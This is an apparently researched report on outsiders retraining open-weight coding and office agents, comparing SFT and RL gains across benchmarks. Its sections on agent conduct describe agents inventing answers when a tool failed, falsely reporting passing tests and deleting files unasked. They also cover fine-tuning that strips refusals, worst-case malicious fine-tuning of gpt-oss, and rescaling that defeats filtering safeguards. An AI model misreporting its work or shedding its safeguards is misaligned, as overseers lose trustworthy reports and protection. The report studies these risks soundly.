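Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-1.7* that such gains are evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that a model has little left to gain once its developer has trained it heavily with RL. The results support this, because both starting models were already finished agents. The evidence is weakest on FrontierCode, where SWE-1.7 gained most, because Cognition designed that test and applied the same principles of good software engineering when training the model. Other groups created the remaining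 tests, but Cognition published all the scores.

SWE-2 beats the leading closed models or comes within a few points of them on three of its four tests. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 4, it scores 27.3%, compared with 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cognition's training improved K3 about as much on Terminal-Bench 4 as on the other tests, but this was far too little to close the gap.

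Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is the best-documented effort at this scale. It started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of further training. The first was continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction on new data, in this case mostly code. Cursor used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then lengthened them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. In the second stage, Cursor updated all the weights using RL on a large set of coding tasks.

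Moonshot published K2.5 only as a post-trained checkpoint, so Cursor appears to have resumed pretraining on a finished agent. Cursor had reason to expect this to help because of a smaller experiment. It gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same SFT and RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL earned more reward afterwards.

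Cursor compared K2.5 with two other possible starting models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested them on answering questions about software libraries, tracking a file through many edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. K2.5 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. K2.5 also ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. Cursor ignored agentic benchmarks because RL can change agentic skill so much that the starting score predicts little. An open-weight agent's knowledge may therefore be its most valuable part for an outsider with enough tasks and compute to retrain it.

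### How much did Composer 2 gain?

The answer depends heavily on the test and on whose score for K2.5 serves as the baseline.

| Test | K2.5, measured by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, K2.5 did 7.9 points worse in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's own evaluation. Most of the apparent gain on that test may therefore come from Composer 2 learning to work in Cursor's harness. This helps Cursor's customers, who use that harness, but it is weak evidence of better coding in general. Cursor's team calls the two models' performance on this test similar, effectively accepting the smaller gain measured against Moonshot's score. The Terminal-Bench gain is more convincing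 because it exceeds ten points over either K2.5 score.

CursorBench shows the largest gain, 25.3 points, and is the hardest to interpret. Cursor built it from its own engineers' sessions, and its tasks look more like everyday requests than those in public benchmarks do. The median task description has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10. But the test is private, and Cursor trained the model in the same harness and on similar kinds of work. The gain therefore combines better coding with familiarity with the harness and the type of task, and outsiders cannot measure how much each contributed.

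One comparison from outside Cursor suggests that Composer 2 is a real improvement on K2.5. In public tests by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76%, according to Synopticon Research. Composer 2 reached 95% when it could consult a documentation file, so knowledge of the framework probably accounts for much of the difference between models on this test. The harness may also account for some of it.

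Cursor also checked whether RL had taught the model to solve new problems or only to repeat its rare successes more reliably. The usual method is to give a model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This best-of-*K* score rose along with the average score during Cursor's run. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. That is plausible, but the score can also rise when a model gets more reliable at tasks it could already solve. A model that solves a task once in a hundred attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. A stronger check is whether the trained model solves tasks that the original never solves in a very large number of attempts.

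Cursor says that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. That makes Cursor's share three times the base's, although Synopticon Research puts it at four times. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Build Fast with AI describes a company chart that attributes 7.5% of the compute to Kimi K2, 7.5% to K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. These shares don't show how much of the model's ability came from each company. RL works only on a model that can already solve some of its tasks, so Cursor's training would have achieved little without Moonshot's base model. The shares also depend on whether Cursor counted the compute for generating rollouts, which is a large part of the compute used in RL.

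### What Cursor built and what it bought

Cursor ran its practice tasks on Anyrun, its own sandbox platform. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with a full development setup, including a browser. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and start more than 500 a second. A separate service filters their internet access. Some of the agent's tools, such as searching code by meaning, rely on services outside the sandbox, so Cursor kept a shadow copy of its product's backend for the agent to call during training.

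The team also wrote its own low-precision code for graphics chips. With one number format, using faster, approximate division made training diverge after about a hundred steps.

Cursor's existing product gave it a head start. Anyrun already ran the company's cloud agents, and the harness and backend came from the product. The company's RL tasks follow the mix of requests that developers make in Cursor, which a group without such a product would have to guess.

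Cursor paid Fireworks AI to generate rollouts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Fireworks' machines generated these attempts, while Cursor's own software computed the updates. Moonshot's statement, as quoted by Willison, could suggest that Fireworks had a broader role and ran the whole training process, because it refers to Fireworks' "hosted RL and inference platform".

For Composer 2.5, Cursor went back to the same K2.5 checkpoint and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a well-tested codebase but keeps the rest working. The model in training must then write the feature again, and the existing tests grade the result. An outsider can make tasks this way from any well-tested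 codebase, without bug reports. But the deleted code may survive elsewhere. Composer 2.5 recovered one function's signature from a leftover cache.

Cursor also addressed the problem that one score for a whole rollout says little about any single step. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects its reward. The correction has four steps:

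1. Cursor finds the turn where the model made the mistake.
2. It inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools.
3. With the hint in view, the same model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it gave with the hint, for that turn only.

The model acts as its own teacher, so the method does not depend on access to a stronger one.

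An outsider's lead over the original developer can be brief, judging by a competitor's tests. Pan and colleagues found that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 76.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 25.6% on FrontierCode. Moonshot's own later model, Kimi K2.7, beat it on the last two, with 73.5% and 30.1%. Cognition, which ran the tests, competes with Cursor, and Composer may have been at a disadvantage outside its usual harness. But Moonshot kept improving its model while Cursor trained an older one, and Cursor is now training a larger model of its own from scratch.

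### Office work with public software

Cursor and Cognition trained with private software, but Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a run with the public SkyRL framework. Mercor started from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and trained it with reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The run used 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat.

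After training, the model solved 27.29% of the 480 tasks in the APEX-Agents benchmark at the first attempt, up from 16.11%. Mercor measured the scores, created the benchmark and sells the training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the result. None of the simulated companies or prompts in the training set appear in the benchmark, though the tasks have the same form. Mercor released the training script, the trained weights and the evaluation records, so others can check the score, but they would have to buy or write similar tasks to repeat the training.

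Mercor first tested its set-up on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and much of the work was repairing the harness. A PowerPoint tool returned an empty answer even when it had worked, some Python packages were missing, and the PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing these and similar faults raised the untrained model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as one full pass through the training tasks would have in the unrepaired harness. A group that repairs its harness during a project and compares the trained model with an old baseline could easily mistake the gain from repairs for learning.

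The team then trained the model on only 32 tasks to see whether it could master them, since a failure would point to a fault in the set-up. The model struggled to learn tasks graded by comparing files before and after the attempt, because the comparison software was extracting the changes badly. The model could learn these tasks once Mercor replaced the software.

Changes to the algorithm mattered less. Giving each prompt, rather than each token, equal weight in an update added 3.9 points. Warning the model during training when it had used 80% of its context added 3.0. Training as a whole raised both models by 10 to 12 points, which led Mercor to conclude that data matters more than the algorithm. Mercor sells data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but academic work on smaller models also suggests this.

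Most of the improvement carried over to a different harness. Mercor trained the models with dedicated tools for documents and email, then tested them in OpenCode, where they had only code and file tools. The smaller model, which had come to rely on writing code, kept more of its gain. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is quite unlike office work, and their scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not change beyond the margin of error. However, the larger model still completed only 27% of the benchmark's tasks at the first attempt.

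### Starting again from a base checkpoint

Prime Intellect, the company behind the prime-rl framework, built INTELLECT-3 from the base checkpoint of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, and did all the post-training itself. Its model can therefore be compared directly with the version post-trained by the original developer, Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect's model scored higher than Z.ai's on all six tests used.

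| Test | GLM-4.5-Air, post-trained by Z.ai | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

The training had two stages of SFT, largely on examples that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 had generated, followed by RL. Including trial runs, it used a cluster of 512 H200 chips for two months. At Fireworks' list price of $8 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6 million, though a large customer would probably pay less.

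This is good evidence that an outsider can match or beat a developer's post-training, but none of the six tests measures an agent working through a long task. The RL mix did include agentic tasks, with web research and software repairs alongside mathematics, science, logic and short programming problems, and the team prepared more than 20,000 sandbox images of software projects. The agentic datasets in the second SFT stage added only 3.3 billion tokens to about 217 billion tokens of mostly reasoning and chat data. Senghaas and colleagues planned to continue with a greater focus on agentic environments, and noted that rewards were still rising when the run ended.

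### Small models that learned from larger ones

Academic groups have mostly worked with smaller models and relied more on SFT. In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (*Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 rollouts they generated with the open-weight model GLM-4.7. Without RL, the average score over seven agentic benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. This is one of the broader improvements, because the benchmarks include financial research and work with medical records as well as coding. The team measured all the scores itself. It gave each model the better of its results in two harnesses, which reduces the risk of mistaking unfamiliarity with a harness for a lack of skill.

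The team ran more than 100 experiments to find out which data to use. It compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 rollouts from each. The resulting models scored between zero and 32.3% on a set of 100 software repairs. Generating more rollouts for the same tasks stopped helping beyond about 31,600 examples, but rewriting some of the tasks into new variants brought further gains.

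The team lacked the compute to run RL on models larger than 8 billion parameters. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs. It started from a model trained to imitate 10,000 rollouts and raised its average on three core benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7%. Across all seven benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 27.9%, compared with 27.4% for a model of the same size trained on 100,000 rollouts without RL. RL on about 5,000 tasks was therefore roughly as effective as training on ten times as many rollouts.

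In *Klear-AgentForge*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained the Qwen3-8B base model on tool use, programming contests and software repair. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 2.4 billion tokens of data, much of it from stronger models, followed by reinforcement learning. Their final model solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked bugs. When the group tested Qwen's own post-trained version, it solved 8.0%.

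Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model has the fullest set of baselines. *MiMo-V2.6* reports scores for the original Qwen3.5-9B, for the model after SFT on MiMo's rollouts, and again after RL on the released tasks. Scores rose at both stages in all 11 evaluations, which cover coding, cybersecurity, general office work and visual design. Xiaomi ran the evaluations itself, and four of them come from the same distributions as its training tasks. Xiaomi is also far from a typical outsider, because it owns a trillion-parameter agent that could act as teacher.

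In a separate coding experiment, Xiaomi tested the model in seven harnesses. It used four of them in RL and held out Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. The original Qwen model scored between 36.4% and 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. After SFT, the range narrowed to between 58.5% and 65.3%. The model gained less than five points in its best harness and over 27 in its worst, so SFT had mainly taught it to cope with unfamiliar software.

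RL then improved the score in every harness. The average gains below are in percentage points.

| Test | Gain from RL in the four training harnesses | Gain from RL in the three held-out harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Xiaomi's own coding test | 7.4 | 3.9 |

Between half and nearly all of the improvement carried over to harnesses not used in training. A score from the training harness alone would have overstated the improvement, most of all on Xiaomi's own test.

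### How much comes from SFT and how much from RL?

For the small models, the improvement can be roughly divided between training stages because their developers published scores for each stage. Mercor's model is included for comparison, although it had no SFT stage.

| Model | Test | Start | After SFT | After RL | Gain from SFT | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-AgentForge 8B | SWE-bench Verified | 8.0 | 38.2 | 40.4 | 30.2 | 2.2 |
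| OpenThoughts-Agent 8B | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 5.3 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent 8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| MiMo 9B | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| MiMo 9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo 9B | AutomationBench (office software) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 2.8 |
| Mercor 397B | APEX-Agents | 16.1 | – | 27.3 | – | 11.2 |

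SFT added an average of 16.2 points across Xiaomi's 11 evaluations, and RL added another 7.5. Without the four in-house tests, the gains were 12.1 and 5.9, so SFT accounts for about two thirds of the total either way. SFT tends to contribute most where the starting model fails almost completely, as Qwen3-8B did at repairing software. RL added more where the model was already competent, as Qwen3.5-9B was on SWE-bench Verified.

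These shares depend on each other. SFT comes first and produces the easy gains. It also makes RL possible, because a model that fails nearly every attempt gets almost no training signal. When Raoof and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B, its average on their three core tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%.

The two methods also have different limits. SFT taught all three small models skills that a stronger model already had. That is an inexpensive way to catch up, but it offers less to someone improving the strongest open-weight agent, because there is no clearly better open model to imitate. Cognition's gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points over K3 came from RL, and they better indicate what outsiders can add at the frontier than the 22 points OpenThoughts-Agent gained by imitation. Composer 2's gains are harder to attribute, because Cursor combined RL with a large amount of extra pretraining.

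### Attempts that failed

Companies seldom announce a training run that achieved nothing, so the published record probably makes retraining look more reliable than it is. Academic papers report such runs more often. Raoof and colleagues repeated their RL run with eight different sources of tasks, changing nothing else. With six of them, the average test score moved by less than two points, which is how much repeated runs differ anyway. Training reward rose on every source, so the model was learning something even in these six runs, but little of it carried over to the tests.

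Surprisingly, the most helpful source was a set of short programming-contest problems, each solved with a single Python function and no searching through a large project. Training on them raised the model's score on software repairs from 23.7% to 35.7%, whereas training on a set of actual repair tasks left it almost unchanged. The model may have had little more to learn from the repair tasks because it had already imitated rollouts on tasks from that set during supervised fine-tuning. Raoof and colleagues found that training on the contest problems replaced the model's long search loops with a compact routine of exploring, writing a patch and submitting it.

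Training on rollouts from the strongest teacher can also produce a worse model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on the benchmarks, but the model trained on its rollouts did worst, averaging 11.9% against 18.2% for the one trained on GLM-4.7's.

Wang and colleagues applied their SFT data to a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. Nearly all its scores fell to about zero because it produced so much reasoning before calling a tool that it reached its 64,000-token limit without finishing the task. In their RL on software repairs, the training reward jumped after about 40 steps, when tasks began to repeat, but performance on held-out tasks began to fall. Cursor avoids this risk by never training on the same prompt twice, which requires a very large supply of tasks.

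### What the successful efforts share

Every successful RL run started from a model that could already do some of the work, either because its developer had trained it well or because the outsiders had first trained it with SFT. The groups also had many tasks with reliable graders. Cursor and Cognition made or gathered their own, Mercor had its commercial collection, and the academic groups built on public sets. None relied on the original developer's private environments. This supports the view that outsiders can extend an agent's skill without reproducing its original training.

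The groups differ more clearly in funding than in method. Similar forms of RL have worked on models with 8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, but only companies with products to sell have applied them to the largest models. These companies trained for the work their customers pay for and have reported little about how the models perform on other tasks. Cognition's published results for SWE-2 cover only coding, so they don't show whether K3 kept its other abilities after retraining.

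None of these efforts has improved a frontier-scale agent across many domains at once. Mercor covered three professions with a model about a seventh the size of K3. INTELLECT-3 trained on a broad mixture but published no agentic scores. OpenThoughts-Agent covered a broad range of tasks, but by imitation and with a 32-billion-parameter model. General Reasoning's run was broader still, with 147 environments, but its model had 120 billion parameters. Xiaomi improved its 9B model in four domains, but it ran RL separately for each one, so the gains are in four different checkpoints.

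Wang and colleagues tried two ways of combining skills from different domains in one model. They first trained a separate model for each kind of task and merged the weights, which lowered the score on software repairs from 40.4% to 39.4%. They then trained a single model, alternating between tool use and repairs. It did nearly as well as the separate models, but skill in one task did not help with the other, and they had to monitor the run closely to prevent a collapse.

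Xiaomi's main run shows that these difficulties can be overcome. It raised a trillion-parameter model's scores in coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity at the same time. The RL cost $2.6 million, which several outsiders could afford, and public software can now handle models of this size. Outsiders would still need tens of thousands of graded tasks across all four domains, hard enough to challenge a strong agent, and nobody has released such a collection.

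## Can outsiders change how a released agent behaves?

Two agents can fix the same share of bugs but differ in conduct, which covers when an agent asks before acting, what it refuses, whether it reports failure, and how it treats instructions that it finds in a web page or a tool's output. For example, one of them might delete a folder without asking, or report that the tests passed when it could not run them. Most of the benchmarks in the previous section reveal little about conduct because they measure only whether the agent finished the task.

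Outsiders can weaken a model's refusals with little data, sometimes without meaning to. Teaching a model a new habit that holds throughout long tasks is usually harder. A refusal is often a single decision at the start of a response, and a model that refuses less often is already less safe. A habit such as asking before every deletion has to hold every time. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of asking before each deletion, it will ask before all 20 deletions in a task only 36% of the time.

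### How easily refusals weaken

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers seven chat models fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Two similar collections weakened refusals in 33 of 42 runs. Data for narrow tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly had little effect.

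After full fine-tuning, models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests, more than after LoRA. A mixture-of-experts model complied with only 11% to 22%. Compliance varied by up to 26 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. A simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the models' internal activity, so the models had kept the distinction but acted on it less often.

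People also remove refusals on purpose. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the platform had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken an agent's refusals by accident. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models on harmless agent tasks made them better at those tasks, but also more likely to carry out harmful instructions and less likely to refuse them. Developers usually collect such data under ordinary conditions, so it rarely includes cases where the model should refuse.

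*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, presents evidence that safe conduct in agents can survive later training for helpfulness. However, all 19 open-weight models in that study scored poorly on agent safety before any further training, so someone who downloads such an agent has little safe conduct to lose and would have to add it. That proved difficult in the study, where the models never found strategies that were both safe and helpful, whatever the order of training, even though the training data contained some.

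### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make them. Developers had usually tested whether a model refused unsafe prompts, which does not show how a modified copy would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger model as a capable attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

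Wallace and colleagues made one version that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared these with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The fine-tuned models did worse than o3 overall. The team concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method but not whether the weights should be released.

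In this study, the model's conduct was much easier to change than its skill. Removing its refusals left its general abilities largely intact. Increasing its dangerous skills was harder, even with OpenAI's own RL software and private datasets. An outsider with only the weights would have had to replace both, so the study was a fairly cautious estimate of what outsiders could do in 2025. It is a poor guide to current models because public software can now run RL on much stronger ones. The comparison also understated what the other open-weight models could do, because they did not get the same extra training.

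The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 without fine-tuning it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

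An attacker would thus have had little need to remove K3's refusals in this field. The network had no active defenders, and K3 was well behind the leading closed models, so the results do not show that it could break into well-protected companies. They also do not give an upper limit for a version with further training, the kind of limit the gpt-oss study was designed to estimate.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

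If outsiders can train refusals away, a developer may prefer a model that never learned the dangerous material. The usual method is to filter that material out of the pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, meaning the hardest to undo. It cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which recovering the filtered knowledge took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens.

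Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can limit knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does not build durable safeguards around simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A plausible reason is that restoring a field of knowledge takes a great many facts, whereas a few examples can change a tendency.

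In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

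| Model size | Filtering alone | Unlearning after pretraining | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression made recovery take 20 times as much text as filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, which would cost about $3 to train on at Tinker's price for a nine-billion-parameter model. The method would have to become far more effective in large models to deter a determined attacker.

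Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering is as durable as it appears. They show that two versions of a model can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. For example, a tiny model that computes *y* = *abx*, with weights *a* and *b*, gives the same output with *a* = *b* = 1 as with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product *ab* in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 in the first version and about 100 in the second, so the second initially learns about 50 times as fast.

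The team applied a change of this kind to the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, then fine-tuned it on the subject that the filter had targeted:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may offer little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can use rescaling, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling removed the gap on the training questions but only about 60% of the gap on new ones. The runs were also short and used plain gradient descent, so other optimisers might give a different result. Still, the finding shows that slow relearning in one test does not prove that a model cannot relearn quickly.

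None of these methods protects good conduct itself. Filtering can leave a gap in an agent's knowledge of a field, but it cannot make the agent keep asking for permission after someone has trained it not to. Developers also cannot recall faulty weights once they have released them openly. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, whose existing copies nobody can withdraw. A developer may publish a correction, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that corrections help only if downstream developers adopt them.

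### Teaching an agent to admit failure

Simple habits can be easy to instil. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to look up places and do calculations with tools, then broke a tool that the task depended on. In 12% of these cases, the original model reported that it could not finish. After supervised fine-tuning on recordings of successful work, it almost never did so and made up answers instead. The team then altered 30% of the training examples, in part by adding fatal errors followed by an explicit refusal to continue. With that mixture, the model reported failure in at least 97.8% of cases.

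This counts against a strong version of the asymmetry, because the model learned a new and useful habit from recordings alone, without needing rewards from an environment. But the tasks were short, and the test used the same general kind of failure as the new examples. The habit was also narrow. Training on examples of recovering from errors, with none of giving up, raised the rate to only 1.7%.

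RL produced a different fault. The agent usually noticed that the tool had failed, and might write that it was unavailable, but then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed only for solvable tasks, which gave the agent no reason to stop. An outsider who wants honest reports from an RL-trained agent would therefore need some impossible tasks in the training set, and a verifier that rewards the agent for recognising them.

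Training broader behaviours has taken more data. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to act safely on 15,222 tasks, in synthetic environments with 323 tools. Another model judged the safety of its actions, and using that judge in both SFT and RL made the agent safer while preserving its general performance. A smaller set of tasks might have been enough, but the work clearly took more effort than adding a few hundred examples.

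*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training cannot put safe action into a model's weights. Deleting a folder is harmless if the user authorised it and harmful otherwise, and the model may not be able to tell from the text it sees whether the user did. The paper proposes least privilege, in which software outside the model allows the agent only the actions it needs. An outsider can do this for any open-weight agent by changing the harness, without training. This is good advice for deletions and payments, but the argument is less convincing as an account of conduct in general, because users often state limits in their instructions, where the model can read them, and restricting permissions does not make an agent report its failures honestly.

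### Cursor's rewards for good habits

When Cursor built Composer 2, it trained the model's behaviour as well as its coding ability. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team added rewards for coding style and communication to the main reward for solving the task. They also penalised poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

During RL, Cursor saw the model develop habits that nobody had planned. It began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal. Cursor occasionally added new rewards to correct such behaviour, which it could do because it was generating fresh rollouts throughout the run and could change how it scored them. Someone fine-tuning on fixed recordings would not see a new habit until they tested the finished model.

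Another reward term discouraged needless work. Cursor subtracted a penalty that grows with effort, but more and more slowly:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here *x* is a weighted total of the agent's tokens, tool calls and turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, raising *x* from 0 to 3 adds 2.0 to the penalty, but raising it from 24 to 27 adds only 0.58. The penalty therefore discourages extra work more strongly on easy questions than on long tasks. The agent also learned to save time by calling several tools at once.

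### How the harness shapes habits

Academic groups can also study how agents behave in real harnesses. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe open software, released in July 2026, that records a harness's calls to the model and turns them into training data, much as Dressage does. They used it to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They used 892 recordings from a stronger model for SFT and 343 tasks for RL. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved at the first attempt.

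| Harness | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT (a simple loop) | 26.1 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| ZeroClaw | 32.5 | 44.5 | 48.5 |
| OpenClaw | 11.4 | 16.7 | 20.9 |
| Codex | 12.2 | 21.1 | 32.5 |

The ReACT and ZeroClaw harnesses accept new tools directly. In OpenClaw and Codex, the model has to read written instructions and call the tools through the command line, and OpenClaw also uses much longer prompts. These differences probably explain much of the gap in scores. Skill learned in one harness only partly carried over to others. A model trained in ZeroClaw alone gained 4.6 points in Codex, compared with 20.3 when the training also included OpenClaw and Codex.

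Reinforcement learning changed how the agent worked as well as how often it succeeded. In ZeroClaw, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls as it used more specialised tools. In Codex, it more often checked what it had written by reading it back, and was more likely to use every service a task required. The agent learned these habits without a separate reward for them, presumably because they help it finish tasks.

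Recovery from errors improved but remained the weakest of the abilities measured. Yu and colleagues suspect that RL alone teaches it poorly and that it needs dedicated data. Their SFT recordings came only from successful attempts, which tend to contain few serious errors. The experiment by Lv and colleagues supports this explanation. After SFT on clean recordings, their agent's accuracy was 45 points below its usual level when a tool returned an instruction to use a different tool. Adding recorded errors and corrections to the training data reduced that loss to 5 points.

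Tasks for training a new behaviour need not be very expensive. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $4.36 and 16 minutes of automated work to create and test each RL task, or about $1,500 for all 343. At that price per task, a set as large as AgentDoG's would cost about $66,000. Writing a verifier that recognises good behaviour is harder, because checking the final files cannot show whether the agent should have asked before changing them.

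### Side effects of narrow training

Narrow training can damage abilities it doesn't target. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen model lost only 8.5 points when a tool redirected it. It lost 45 points after SFT had taught it to carry on as if every step had succeeded. The SFT model also called tools with familiar names even when the current description forbade their use. The RL agent was much better at following such instructions. That is useful when the instructions are genuine, but it could make an agent easier to hijack if an attacker writes them, a risk the experiment did not test. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* reports that teaching models to refuse unsafe inputs also did harm, making multi-step agents fail at ordinary work while leaving them open to attack.

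Training a model on a specific fault can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found broad misconduct in other settings. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites this result from *Nature*. Unlike a model with weakened refusals, which goes along with bad requests, an emergently misaligned model may behave badly even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

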